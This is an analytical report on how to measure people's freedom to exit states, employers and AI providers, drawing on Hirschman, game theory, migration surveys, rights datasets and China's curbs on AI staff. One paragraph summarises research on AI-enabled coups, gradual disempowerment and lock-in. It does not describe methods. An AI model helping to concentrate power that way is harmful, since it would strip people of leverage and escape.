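# Measuring Exit: How Freely Citizens, Firms and AI Users Can Leave

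## Why the ability to leave matters

In economics and political science, exit means leaving a state, a platform or a supplier, or being able to leave without losing too much. Emigrants exit a country, savers exit a currency, and customers exit a software company when they cancel and go elsewhere. The exit cost is everything a person or firm loses by leaving, such as money, time, data and contacts, plus any legal risk. The outside option is the best alternative open to someone who leaves. Scholars care about exit because it lets people escape a bad arrangement and because the prospect of it can make those in charge treat the people who stay better.

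### Hirschman's account

The standard theory comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organisation's performance declines, its members or customers can leave (exit), or stay and try to change it through complaint, protest or voting (voice). For example, union members with poor leaders may quit the union or challenge the leaders. Loyalty is an attachment that keeps some members inside and complaining even though they could leave.

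Hirschman's book was partly a criticism of two disciplines. Economists admired exit and overlooked voice. Milton Friedman, for example, wanted parents to express their views on schools by moving their children, and Hirschman answered that a person less well trained in economics might think the direct way to express a view is to express it. Political scientists studied campaigns and protests but overlooked the fact that discontented people sometimes leave.

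Exit deprives those in charge of revenue, labour or support, and rulers who expect that loss may show restraint before anyone leaves. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) traces this idea to eighteenth-century writers on movable wealth. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a paper claim that let traders send wealth abroad without a trace, because it made sudden seizures pointless and so forced rulers to govern more wisely than they had intended. Adam Smith noted that owners of capital can move it out of a country with a vexatious tax, while landowners cannot move their land.

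### The game between a citizen and a government

Hirschman left his theory in words. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned it into a game with two players. Before play begins, the government has taken something from a citizen, for instance through a new tax, and the game sets the value of that benefit at 1. The citizen now has three choices:

- She can leave, which gives her an exit payoff *E*.
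- She can accept the loss and carry on as before, which gives her 0. Clark and colleagues use the word loyalty for this, though in their model she stays because she is powerless, and affection has nothing to do with it.
- She can use voice at a cost *c*, which covers her effort and any punishment that follows.

If the citizen uses voice, the government either returns the benefit or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave or stay. The government keeps the benefit, worth 1, unless it gives way. It also gains *L* whenever she stays, because a citizen who stays may invest, pay taxes and support it politically.

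Suppose that *c* is 0.2, *E* is 0.3 and *L* is 1.5. We solve the game backwards, starting with the last choice. A citizen whom the government has ignored gets 0.1 by leaving (0.3 minus the 0.2 she spent on voice) and −0.2 by staying, so she leaves. The government can predict this, so it gives way, which brings it 1.5 rather than the 1 it would get by ignoring her. The citizen therefore expects 0.8 from voice, compared with 0.3 from leaving at once and 0 from silence, so she speaks up.

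The other rows of the table change *E*, *L* or both, and hold the cost of voice at 0.2.

| *E* | *L* | Government's payoff if it gives way | Government's payoff if it ignores her | What the citizen does | Her final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 (she leaves) | Uses voice and wins | 0.8 |
| −0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 (she stays) | Stays silent | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 (she leaves) | Leaves at once | 0.3 |
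| −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 (she stays) | Stays silent | 0 |

Voice succeeds only in the top row. In general, the citizen needs a credible threat to leave (*E* above 0), and the government must value her staying more than what it took (*L* above 1). If leaving is worse for her than staying, the government can safely ignore her even if it needs her. If the government does not need her, even a credible threat changes nothing. When *E* exceeds 1 − *c* (above 0.8 in this example), she leaves even if protest would succeed, because leaving is better for her than a successful protest. Clark and colleagues use this to explain why wealthy people under repressive regimes so often emigrate when they might have forced a concession.

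A government seems to have no reason to take something it will have to give back. Clark and colleagues account for this by adding an earlier move, in which the government decides whether to take the benefit at all, and by making protest costly to the government as well. With the numbers in the top row, the government would earn 1.5 minus the cost of the protest if it took the benefit and 1.5 if it left the citizen alone, so it leaves her alone. Her ability to leave protects her completely, even though nobody emigrates or complains.

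This makes measurement difficult. In the second row, where she cannot leave, the government takes the benefit and again nobody emigrates or complains. Counting departures or protests would therefore give zero in both countries. Clark and colleagues draw the same lesson from East Germany, whose quiet population looked loyal until a way out opened in 1989.

### How far the result reaches

The claim that voice needs a credible exit is less sweeping than it sounds, because Clark and colleagues count any withdrawal of support as exit, including a vote against the incumbent, shorter working hours or a transfer of savings. If voting is counted as voice instead, as in Hirschman's scheme, people who cannot leave the country may still have a strong threat, because they can vote the government out. The game shows that citizens are powerless if they can withhold nothing the government needs, but not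 that a closed border alone makes them powerless.

*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to Clark and colleagues, raises a deeper objection. Their game assumes that a group able to act together already exists, that both sides know everything relevant, and that one side's gain is the other's loss. Without these assumptions, a lack of exit can strengthen voice. For example, suppose a dictator is considering a fivefold increase in the price of water. Nobody can give up water, so people who would otherwise stay quiet have a reason to join a protest, and each person who joins makes it safer for the next. A ruler unsure how much the public will bear may raise the price in steps and back down at the first signs of organising, long before the protesters could overthrow the government. On this account, governments respond most when leaving is very easy or almost impossible, and least in the wide range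 between, where leaving is too hard for most people but staying is not bad enough to organise against.

That curve is a theoretical proposal, and the article ends with a call for experiments and observational studies to test it. Dowding, John, Mergoupis and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty: Analytic and empirical developments*, found the results of earlier attempts to test Hirschman "somewhat disappointing". They attributed this to a scheme that is more complex than it looks, because researchers have to separate different kinds of exit and of voice before they can derive anything testable. The safest reading is that a credible exit is one important source of leverage, and that its strength depends on how much each side needs the other.

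### When easy exit weakens voice

Hirschman did not think that more exit was always better. His best-known example is a public school in decline. The parents who care most about quality notice first and can also explain what has gone wrong. If private schools are available, these parents leave. The school loses its most capable critics but, because it is publicly funded, has little reason to win them back. Officials may even welcome the drop in complaints. Hirschman suggested that a tight monopoly might be preferable in such cases, since demanding parents would stay and keep complaining.

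Emigration can work the same way. Hirschman observed that the ships leaving Europe before the First World War carried many actual or potential socialists and reformers. He cited a study of Italy that found the socialist vote was weaker where emigration was higher. Some rulers have allowed emigration for this reason. The Cato Institute describes the Mariel boatlift of 1980, when Cuba briefly relaxed its limits on emigration, as a safety valve that arguably strengthened the regime.

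Other cases point the opposite way. In the late 1950s Ireland was losing about 15 residents per thousand each year, mostly to Britain. Political parties began to compete over remedies, and in 1958 a national economic plan meant to keep people at home won acceptance without opposition. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open whether the plan or a weakening British economy caused the fall. People can also keep their voice after they leave. According to the Cato Institute, Mexican emigrants in the United States helped end the long rule of the Institutional Revolutionary Party.

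The game helps explain why the same number of departures can relieve or alarm a government, depending on whether it needs the people who leave. Cuba's government had little use for the people it let go, so it lost little when they left and was rid of critics. Ireland's government needed the people who were leaving and changed its policies to keep them.

Leaving can also be too easy. In 1944 the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described how, among the Nambikuara of Brazil, families unhappy with a chief joined another band, and whole bands formed and vanished within months. Hirschman concluded that no state can survive if people can leave with almost no difficulty and routinely do. Lasting institutions normally require some difficulty in leaving, so a sensible measure would test whether that difficulty is bearable rather than treat zero as the target.

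### Who leaves, and what counts as leaving

Citizens, firms and users of AI services all exit, but they leave different things behind. A citizen who emigrates leaves a territory and its government, and usually a home, a job and most of her daily contacts. A firm can leave a country by moving its money, its legal seat or its factories, and it can leave a supplier without moving. Someone who stops using an AI service does not have to move either, but she gives up her past conversations, her stored preferences and the connections she set up to other tools. A company that has built products on one provider's model has more to rebuild if it leaves.

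Citizens, firms and AI users also differ in leverage. Capital usually moves more easily than labour, which Clark and colleagues consider a main reason governments listen to investors more than to workers. Their example is the 2008 financial crisis, when the US government rescued banks quickly and carmakers reluctantly. The example is weaker than it looks, because a collapsing bank also endangers other banks faster than a collapsing carmaker endangers other carmakers. A single subscriber has very little leverage over a large provider. *Taking Voice Seriously* makes this point about health care, where a provider hardly notices one patient leaving if another takes their place. The same applies to AI services with many millions of users, so restraint on those providers has to come from large customers, or from many small ones leaving together.

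Some events look like exit in the statistics but aren't, and expulsion is the clearest example. Authoritarian governments have often deported their opponents. An exile crosses the same border as an emigrant, but the ruler makes the decision, and the exile's threat to leave never carried any leverage. Expulsion can be hard to distinguish from voluntary exit. Among the Kayapó of Brazil, whoever loses a formal duel has to leave the village, but the Kayapó themselves explain that the loser is too ashamed to stay.

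The counterpart in commerce is a cut-off, where a provider closes an account, withdraws a product or stops serving a country, and users lose the service without choosing to leave. Being able to leave easily gives customers power over a provider, but the ability to cut them off gives the provider power over those who have no alternative. A good alternative protects customers from the harm of a cut-off and from the power that the threat of one gives the provider.

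Partial exit means withdrawing only some of what one has at stake, as when a family moves its savings abroad but stays in the country. It is often the only form of exit people have, and it can restrain a government, as Montesquieu hoped. But it is available mainly to people with savings. Hirschman warned that in his own day the wealthy often moved capital to block taxes and social reforms that would have curbed their privileges. If money can leave a country freely but people cannot, a measure that adds the two kinds of exit together would hide the difference.

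### Exit and lasting power

Writers on advanced AI start from the other half of the game, the government's dependence on its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and participation, and that this pressure would fade as AI replaced both. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues similarly that seizures of power have so far required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials who could refuse, and that AI systems could do their work instead. In the game, *L* would then fall below 1. The threat to leave would no longer restrain the ruler or the company, as in the third row of the table, but the citizen could still save herself by leaving. If she could not leave either, she would be in the bottom row, with no leverage and no escape.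 *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how such a situation could become permanent, since advanced AI could let an institution hold to fixed goals for far longer than human successors ever have. This is the most speculative of the three arguments, because it assumes that the AI stays reliable and that no outside rival intervenes. The worry about exit does not depend on permanence, because a regime that no longer needs its people and does not let them leave could do great harm within a single lifetime.

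## What a measure of exit has to capture

The number of people who leave is an unreliable measure of how freely they can go. In the game between the citizen and the government, a count of zero could mean that citizens are protected or that they are captive. A high count is also ambiguous, since the people leaving may be using their freedom or fleeing danger. De Haas (2021) notes in *A theory of migration* that more than half the people of Guyana and Suriname live abroad, although the countries they move to restrict their entry. People in neighbouring French Guiana are French citizens with full rights to move, and few of them go. A ranking by departures would put French Guiana last, although its people are the freest of the three to leave. They also have better living conditions and social security, and so less reason to go.

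### A simple model

Three quantities are enough to separate these cases. *S* is the value a person places on staying, *O* is the value of her outside option, and *C* is her exit cost. All three must be in the same unit, such as thousands of dollars over the next ten years. She leaves when *O* − *C* is greater than *S*.

The same quantities determine how much worse things can get before she leaves. She stays until *S* falls to *O* − *C*, so she will bear a fall of up to *S* − (*O* − *C*), or (*S* − *O*) + *C*. This margin limits how much a government, an employer or an AI provider can take from her without losing her. In the game by Clark and colleagues, the exit payoff *E* corresponds to *O* − *C* − *S* after the government has taken the benefit, which is the margin with its sign reversed.

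| | *S* | *O* | *C* | *O* − *C* | Margin | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 90 | 5 | 85 | 15 | Stays by preference |
| Boris | 60 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 20 | Stays because he is trapped |
| Clara | 80 | 90 | 5 | 85 | −5 | Leaves for something better |
| David | 5 | 60 | 50 | 10 | −5 | Flees |

Neither Anna nor Boris leaves. Anna prefers where she is to the alternative and could leave at little cost if that changed. Boris would be 30 better off elsewhere, but moving would cost him 50. He will also put up with more than Anna, since a fall of 16 in *S* would make her leave but not him. Clara and David both leave, and their margins are equal. But Clara moves from a good situation to a slightly better one and ends up with 85, while David leaves an almost worthless one and ends up with 10.

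The trapped share is the share of people who, like Boris, have an *O* greater than *S* but an *O* − *C* that is not. It can rise without any new barrier, because when life abroad improves, *O* rises and more people at home are worse off by comparison. It can also be zero in a place that is very hard to leave. If *S* and *O* are both 60 and *C* is 50, nobody is trapped, because nowhere is better, yet the government could take 50 from each person before anyone left. Researchers therefore need the margin as well as the trapped share.

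The trapped share also depends on what we include in *C*. Suppose that 35 of Boris's 50 is the loss of living near his relatives. If we instead count their company as part of the value of staying, his figures become *S* = 95, *O* = 90 and *C* = 15. His margin is still 20, but he now stays by preference. Counting lost contacts as an exit cost therefore gives a larger trapped share. This makes good sense for a messaging platform, which could let its users write to people on other services, but less sense for a village, because the whole village can't move with a family that leaves.

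### Four ways to measure exit

Researchers can measure exit by reading the rules, counting departures, finding out what people would pay, or seeing how many leave when conditions get worse. The table applies each method to Anna and Boris, assuming that Boris's costs are financial and that no law stops him from leaving.

| Method | Anna | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Free to leave | Free to leave |
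| Observed departures | Stays | Stays |
| The most each would pay to be elsewhere, if the move itself cost nothing | Nothing | 30 |
| Response to a fall of 16 in *S* | Leaves | Stays |

Rules are the easiest to compare across countries and years, and most indices of capital controls are based on them. But they cover only the legal part of *C*. De Haas points out that a government can grant freedom of movement to people who are too poor to use it.

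Departures show what people do in practice, but they are hard to count because only 45 governments publish migration data. In *Measuring Global Migration Flows using Online Data*, Chi, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead estimated where three billion Facebook users lived each month. They counted someone as a migrant after more than a year in one country followed by more than a year in another, and they adjusted for differences between Facebook users and the general population. Their estimates for New Zealand, which keeps unusually good records, closely matched the official figures. They estimated that 39.1 million people changed country in 2022, or 0.63% of the population of the 181 countries they covered.

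Better counting does not remove the ambiguity. Emigration from Ukraine rose tenfold after the Russian invasion, which was plainly flight. Saudi Arabia had one of the three largest outflows in the world in 2022, but it is also a major destination for contract workers from South Asia, who usually go home when their contracts end. Migration from Hong Kong to the United Kingdom rose more than fifteenfold after the security law of June 2020. But Britain also opened a visa route for many Hong Kong residents in January 2021, so *C* fell soon after *S* did, and the rise reflects both changes.

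Prices can measure *C* itself. Some come from markets, such as the fee a smuggler charges to get someone across a closed border, and others come from surveys. Freihardt (2025), in *Trapped by climate change?*, surveyed villagers along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where riverbank erosion destroys homes. He asked people who had considered moving but lacked the money how much they would need. The median answer was about $5,000, roughly five years' income in an area where households earned about $80 a month.

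Most of them wanted the money for a house or land. A house keeps much of its value, so for a family that spends $5,000 on moving, *C* in the strict sense is less than $5,000. But a family that cannot borrow the money still cannot move. A useful measure of exit cost would record both the cash people need in advance and the amount they lose for good.

People may not do what they say they would do in a survey, but researchers can sometimes check. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, describe surveys in which workers choose between imaginary jobs that differ in pay and conditions. In one study of working arrangements, the answers agreed with what people did in a field experiment. This is encouraging for measures of switching between jobs or software suppliers, but less so for surveys about emigration, which few people have tried and which changes far more of a person's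 life.

### What quitting reveals about an employer's power

Labour economists have studied the response to a shock in the most detail. If workers could move to equally good jobs without expense or effort, an employer who cut pay even slightly would soon lose all of them. If most stay after a cut, the employer has some power to set pay, which economists call monopsony power. They usually measure the response with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity divided by the percentage change in another. A quit elasticity of 2 means a 10% pay cut raises quitting by 20%.

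Suppose a firm with 1,000 workers loses 100 a year and hires 100 to replace them. It then cuts pay by 10%, and quits rise to 120 a year. Lower pay also puts off recruits, and if they respond as strongly as existing workers do, hires fall to 80. After a year the firm is about 40 workers smaller. It keeps shrinking until it has about 670 workers, when the 12% who quit each year equal the 80 it hires. By then a third of the jobs have gone, but the decline takes years, and the firm pays everyone who remains 10% less.

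A firm's labour supply elasticity, η, measures how strongly the size of its whole workforce responds to pay. For small changes in pay, it is the sum of the quit and hiring responses, which is 4 in this example. A firm that maximises profit, and can influence its workforce only through pay, will set the wage at η/(1 + η) of what a worker adds to its revenue. With η at 4, workers get 80% of what they add. If workers could leave without losing anything, η would be infinite and they would get all of it. Naidu and Carr (2022), in *If You Don’t Like Your Job, Can You Always Quit?*, put the quit elasticity at 2 to 3 in the more reliable studies and infer that workers get about 80–85%. Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 estimates of the labour supply elasticity and found a median of 1.9, which would imply that workers get about two-thirds.

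Those shares are less certain than the elasticities. As Caldwell and colleagues stress, a firm may pay more than the formula predicts because the law sets a minimum wage or because better-paid workers try harder. The firm still has market power and could use it if the minimum wage disappeared. Similarly, if a government or an AI provider treats people well, that is not evidence that they could leave.

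A measure taken soon after a shock will also make people look less able to leave than they are. In the worked example, a 10% pay cut shrinks the workforce by only 4% in the first year, so a researcher who stopped there would report an elasticity of 0.4 instead of 4. Caldwell and colleagues cite a study that found an elasticity of 1 to 2 in the short run and 4 to 6 in the long run.

In the model, a pay cut lowers *S*, and the workers who leave are those with small margins. The elasticity therefore shows workers' leverage, but not why the others stay. Some have nowhere better to go, while others have a friendly boss or a short commute. Naidu and Carr acknowledge a similar problem with the plain quit rate, which is low both when people love their jobs and when their alternatives are terrible.

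One way to separate these explanations is to compare people whose outside options differ. In an experiment with Uber, researchers offered drivers 10–50% more per trip for a week. Drivers who could also work for Uber's rival Lyft responded significantly more to the change in pay. But even where switching is easy, people may not respond much. In an experiment on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, researchers varied the pay for labelling images between 5 and 15 cents and found an elasticity of only about 0.1. One possible reason is that people compare only the few options they know about, an obstacle to exit that would not show up in contracts or laws.

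The elasticity also shows a weakness in counting departures. Low-wage workers change jobs often, yet Bassier, Dube and Naidu found in *Monopsony in Movers* (2022) that these workers' departures depend less on pay than those of other workers. Naidu and Carr suggest that many of them quit because of unpredictable schedules and other disruptions in their lives. An employer who cuts their pay therefore loses few extra workers, even though turnover is high. Naidu and Carr also found differences between groups that an average would hide. In American survey data, men's quitting responded almost twice as strongly to pay as women's, and white workers' almost twice as strongly as Black workers'. Their survey method understates all the elasticities, so the gaps between groups are more informative than the levels.

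Economists can rarely apply this method to countries. Governments won't make life worse for randomly chosen citizens, and the severity of a new security law can't be measured as a percentage the way a pay cut can. Disasters can also leave people unable to afford to move. Freihardt argues that erosion gives families a reason to move but destroys the land and savings they would need, although the loss of wealth he measured was not statistically significant. If he is right, when few people leave after a disaster, the reason may be poverty more than contentment. A price rise by an AI provider would be a cleaner test, because it can be measured in money and customers who already use a second provider can react within days.

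### How many people would rather live elsewhere?

For countries, the nearest thing to a direct measure of the trapped share is a survey question. The polling company Gallup asks people around the world whether they would ideally like to move permanently to another country if they had the opportunity. In effect, Gallup is asking them to set *C* aside and compare *O* with *S*. Anyone who says yes and then stays appears to fit the definition of trapped.

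In 2025, 15% of adults worldwide, or about 900 million people, said they would like to move permanently to another country, according to Ray and Pugliese's *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low*. Gallup based the figure on interviews with more than 144,000 adults in 140 countries, using 2023 answers for China. The share was 33% in sub-Saharan Africa, 25% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 21% in the European Union.

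The best year for comparing the wish to leave with actual migration is 2022. Ray and Pugliese's *Desire to Migrate Remains at Record High* reports that 16% of the world's adults, about 900 million people, wished to leave that year. Chi and colleagues estimate that 40.2 million people moved in 2022, with China included, so more than twenty people wished to leave for each one who did. Even if every migrant was among the adults who wished to leave, removing them would lower the 16% by less than one point. The same subtraction from the 2025 figure gives a first estimate that 14% to 15% of the world's adults are trapped.

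That estimate assumes that people who leave wanted to, but some did not. *Migration Aspirations and Intentions (2022)*, based on surveys of language learners in 14 countries and students in 6, found that some respondents intended to emigrate permanently without wanting to. Family was the main reason among the women, and work or study among the men. This causes only a small error in the estimate, because far fewer people migrate than say they want to. Doubt about whether people who say they want to leave mean it makes the estimate much more uncertain.

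### Are wishes cheap?

Telling a pollster that you want to leave your country takes almost no effort. The International Organization for Migration (IOM), in *Less than 0.5 Per Cent of Adults Worldwide Actively Preparing to Migrate*, used Gallup surveys from 2010 to 2015 and found that only 23 million adults were preparing to go. The number of people with plans to migrate also predicted recorded migration well. On this evidence, the wish to leave is a poor predictor of departures, and most people who express it are making no preparations.

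People who wish to emigrate but make no plans may be unable to leave. Someone who knows that she cannot get a visa or pay the fare has no reason to prepare, so high barriers to exit would also produce many wishes and few plans. The IOM gives three reasons why even firm plans fail: restrictive policies, a lack of resources and a change of heart. The first two are barriers to exit, and only a change of heart suggests that the wish was weak.

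Some people probably say they want to leave without being willing to go. In the United States, 40% of women aged 15 to 44 said in 2025 that they would move abroad permanently if they could, up from 10% in 2014. Many of them would face obstacles such as visas, jobs and family, but it is hard to believe that four in ten would go if those disappeared. Some may have said yes to express unhappiness with the country.

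A closed border can also create a wish to cross it. De Haas reports that many young Moroccans call their country a prison because European states make entry so hard, and he doubts that all of them would leave if they could. Before Spain began to require visas in 1991, young Moroccans often spent a few months or years there and then went home. Afterwards, those who got in tended to stay, partly because they feared they would never get in again.

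A survey of wishes would make the opposite error by counting people as content when they cannot leave and have stopped wanting to. Migration scholars call this condition acquiescent immobility. *Environmental immobility*, a systematic review, describes women in very unequal societies who stay at home even during life-threatening disasters because they have come to believe they should not go out.

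Freihardt tried to measure this group. He interviewed 1,515 heads of household before and after the 2021 monsoon, and 1,456 of them stayed in their villages. Of those who stayed, 13% wanted to leave. Another 5% said they preferred to stay, but would want to move if they had enough money. The remaining 82% wanted to stay regardless. The trapped share was therefore 13% or 18%, depending on whether it includes people who preferred to stay only because they lacked the money to move. No law stopped any of them from moving, so a measure based on rules would have put the trapped share at zero.

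The label is uncertain even here. If the 13% stayed because they lacked the means to go, we would expect them to be poorer or less educated than their neighbours, but Freihardt found no significant difference. People who had once considered moving most often told him they had stayed because the erosion had not reached them yet. Some of those who wanted to leave may have stayed because they did not yet have a reason to go, rather than because they lacked the money.

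These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows their relative size. The figure of 14% to 15% is therefore only a rough guide to how many people might be trapped, and changes in it are especially hard to interpret. In Honduras, the share of adults who wanted to emigrate fell to 35% in 2025, after exceeding 50% in several earlier years. Over the same period, the United States tightened its immigration policy, and the share of Hondurans who named it as their preferred destination dropped from 71% to 36%. Life in Honduras may have improved, or the United States may have become less appealing. But people may also have given up on leaving because it had become harder, in which case the measured share of trapped people fell when it should have risen.

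### When other countries refuse entry

A person can be free to leave her country and still have nowhere to go. This is unavoidable when as many people want to move as Gallup's figures show. In *How Migration Could Reshape Populations and Labor Forces*, Ray and Pugliese calculated that if everyone who wished to move did so, Canada's adult population would grow by 225% and that of the United States by 37%, while Sierra Leone would lose 81% of its people aged 15 to 29. Canada could not take in that many people and remain the country they had hoped to move to, so *O* would fall as they arrived. Each respondent may be right that she would be better off there, but not if all the others move too.

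Refusals also visibly affect migration. Chi and colleagues found that global migration fell by 64% at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because many countries imposed border controls. Far fewer people could leave, even though their own governments had not necessarily become more repressive.

Whether this is a flaw in the trapped share depends on what the measure is for. The origin of the barrier does not matter for measuring how much a government can take from its people, because a citizen whom no other country will admit cannot credibly threaten to leave. But it matters a great deal for judging the government's own conduct. Suppose that 10 of Boris's exit cost of 50 comes from his own government's rules and 40 from the difficulty of getting in elsewhere. If his government abolished all its restrictions, *C* would fall to 40 and *O* − *C* would rise to 50. The government would then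 let everyone leave, but Boris would still be trapped, because 50 is less than the 60 he gets by staying.

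## Measuring whether citizens can leave

### The right to leave and its limits

International law recognises a right to leave. In 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and its Article 13 gives everyone the right "to leave any country, including his own, and to return to his country". Unlike the Declaration, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) is a treaty, and its Article 12 obliges the governments that have ratified it to let people leave. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it.

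Article 12 allows a government to restrict departures if its law provides for this and the restriction is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of other people. Slipowitz, White and Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *No Way In or Out*, explain that the restriction must also be proportionate and must not depend on a person's race, sex, religion or political opinions. Under this test, a government could normally take a murder suspect's passport before trial, but it could not take a journalist's passport because of her articles. Governments must also issue passports, since the right to leave is of little use without travel documents.

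People have a right to leave their own country but no general right to enter another. They may seek asylum, and refugee law forbids states from sending refugees back to persecution, but otherwise each state decides which foreigners to admit. The main datasets score only what a government does to its own citizens, so they would include only 10 of Boris's exit cost of 50.

### How the datasets score a country

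One of the two main datasets, CIRIGHTS, began as CIRI, named after the political scientists David Cingranelli and David Richards. Its coders work mainly from the US State Department's annual human rights reports. They give a country 0 if it severely restricts foreign travel, 1 if it restricts it somewhat and 2 if it does not restrict it. *Freedom of Foreign Movement and Travel*, a guide from the Quality of Government (QoG) Institute in Gothenburg, counts as restrictions exit visas, delayed passports, lists of people who may not leave, limits on how long citizens may stay abroad and the loss of property if they stay too long. A low score can therefore reflect penalties for leaving as well as bans on it.

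The other dataset is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), whose method Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2025), in *V-Dem Codebook v15*, set out. V-Dem asks experts on each country whether its citizens are free to travel abroad and to emigrate. They choose among five answers, which in shortened form are:

| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Citizens can rarely leave, and those who break the rules face severe punishment |
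| 1 | The authorities systematically restrict travel, especially for opponents or particular groups |
| 2 | Leading opponents or particular groups face restrictions, but ordinary citizens travel freely |
| 3 | Minor restrictions exist, such as exit visas, but they are not aimed at opponents |
| 4 | The authorities do not restrict travel or emigration |

Several experts, usually five or more, rate each country in each year. Because some experts are stricter than others, V-Dem combines their answers with a statistical model instead of simply averaging them. Suppose Expert A answers 2 wherever Expert B answers 3. The model can estimate this difference from the cases both have rated, and then treat A's 2 and B's 3 as the same judgement. It also gives less weight to experts whose answers fit poorly with everyone else's. The result is a continuous score with a range of uncertainty.

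North Korea forbids almost all foreign travel, which fits a 0 on both scales. In India most people can travel freely, but officials have stopped Kashmiri journalists at the airport, which fits a 1 on CIRI's scale and a 2 on V-Dem's. A country that stops only criminal suspects and people under court orders fits the top score on both. These scores are interpretations of the definitions, and the published ones may differ because the coders also weigh evidence about other groups. CIRI has one category for all countries between those with nearly closed borders and those with open ones, while V-Dem has three.

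Both datasets lag behind events. V-Dem publishes each spring and covers the years up to the previous December, so a ban that began in May 2026 would first affect the scores published in spring 2027. The CIRIGHTS series in QoG's collection stops at 2020.

### Bans on chosen people

Few governments now close their borders to everyone, as communist states did during the Cold War. Most that restrict exit target particular people. Slipowitz and colleagues, writing for the American monitoring organisation Freedom House, found that at least 55 governments restrict movement to punish, coerce or control people they see as threats. They identified four tactics, and Freedom House's *Authoritarians Tighten Controls on Freedom of Movement* gives the number of governments that use each.

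| Tactic | Governments | People it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Travel bans | at least 40 | Those trying to leave or to return |
| Control of passports and other documents | at least 38 | Those at home and those abroad |
| Refusal of consular services | at least 12 | Those already abroad |
| Revocation of citizenship | 7 | Mostly those already abroad |

The four counts add up to 97, so the average government on the list uses nearly two of the tactics. At least 23 of the 55 governments must use both travel bans and document control, because the counts for those two tactics, 40 and 38, add up to 78.

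The figure of 55 includes countries that restrict return as well as countries that restrict exit. A travel ban in this study can stop a citizen from coming home or from leaving, and two of the four tactics mostly affect people who have already left. In 2023, for instance, Belarus ordered its consulates to stop renewing passports, which affected about 300,000 Belarusians abroad. The risk of being unable to return also raises *C* for people who are still at home and face no exit ban. Jesús Tefel, a Nicaraguan activist in Costa Rica, told Freedom House that he has relatives who are afraid to leave Nicaragua in case the government does not let them back in.

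The researchers looked only at controls on perceived opponents, including people whom a government targets for their ethnicity, religion or gender. They left out limits on movement within a country. They interviewed 31 affected people from Belarus, India, Nicaragua, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, and these interviews are good evidence of how the controls work but not of how common they are. A count of governments also gives the same weight to a government that bans a dozen critics as to one that bans thousands.

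Counting the people banned from leaving would be better, but many bans are secret. Saudi Arabia used to tell people it had banned them, but since 2017 it has increasingly used informal bans, which people discover when they try to fly. The women's rights activist Loujain al-Hathloul completed an official travel ban of nearly three years and still could not leave when it ended. In India, a Kashmiri journalist whom officials had stopped from flying went from office to office asking why and never got an answer.

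Counting refusals at the border would also miss people who have stopped trying to leave. A journalist in India told Freedom House that they no longer apply for scholarships abroad, because being turned back at the airport would waste the money and the opportunity. A measure based on refusals would count this journalist as someone who stays by choice.

Some governments also ban critics' relatives from leaving. Abdullah Alaoudh, the son of an imprisoned Saudi cleric, got out of the country, but 19 members of his family are under unofficial travel bans. The exiled activist Félix Maradiaga says that airlines and bus companies in Nicaragua check passengers against a government list that includes the families of opponents. A critic who could slip across the border alone may stay because of what would happen to the relatives left behind. A score for his own right to travel would not measure the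 risk to their freedom.

### China's controls on AI specialists

China's recent treatment of its AI specialists is a good test of national scores, because the controls are tight for a small group and barely affect anyone else. The controls began as informal advice, with no formal ban. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report from early 2025, describes officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang advising AI leaders to avoid the United States. The officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal technical information or that American authorities would detain them as bargaining chips.

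By May 2026 the advice had become a requirement for some. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* also describes researchers handing their passports to their employers, which it calls an informal exit ban without judicial review. This claim is less certain, because The Next Web credits Bloomberg, whose account mentions approval but not the surrender of passports. Giving up passports would be a tighter restriction, since someone who needs approval but still has her passport might get through an airport in an emergency.

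In September China extended its controls to the families of some AI and chip executives. Their spouses and children now need permission even for short trips, and officials plan to add more people over time, according to two summaries of a second Bloomberg report, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) in Ukraine and 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) in Taiwan. As 黃 notes, this is not a blanket travel ban, and it is unclear whether the rule covers the families of all the restricted specialists. According to InternetUA, official concern had grown after the American company Meta bought the startup Manus, a deal that Beijing later made it undo.

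Between these two reports, China adopted a new regulation on exit and entry, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), an English translation, includes three grounds for stopping a citizen from leaving:

- Immigration authorities can ban people whom they have detained for document fraud or illegal border crossing, for six months to three years.
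- National ministries or provincial governments can ban people for the same length of time if their unlawful acts abroad endangered national security or interests.
- Ministries can ban people who break export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a briefing from the law firm DLA Piper, points out that this ground has no fixed time limit.

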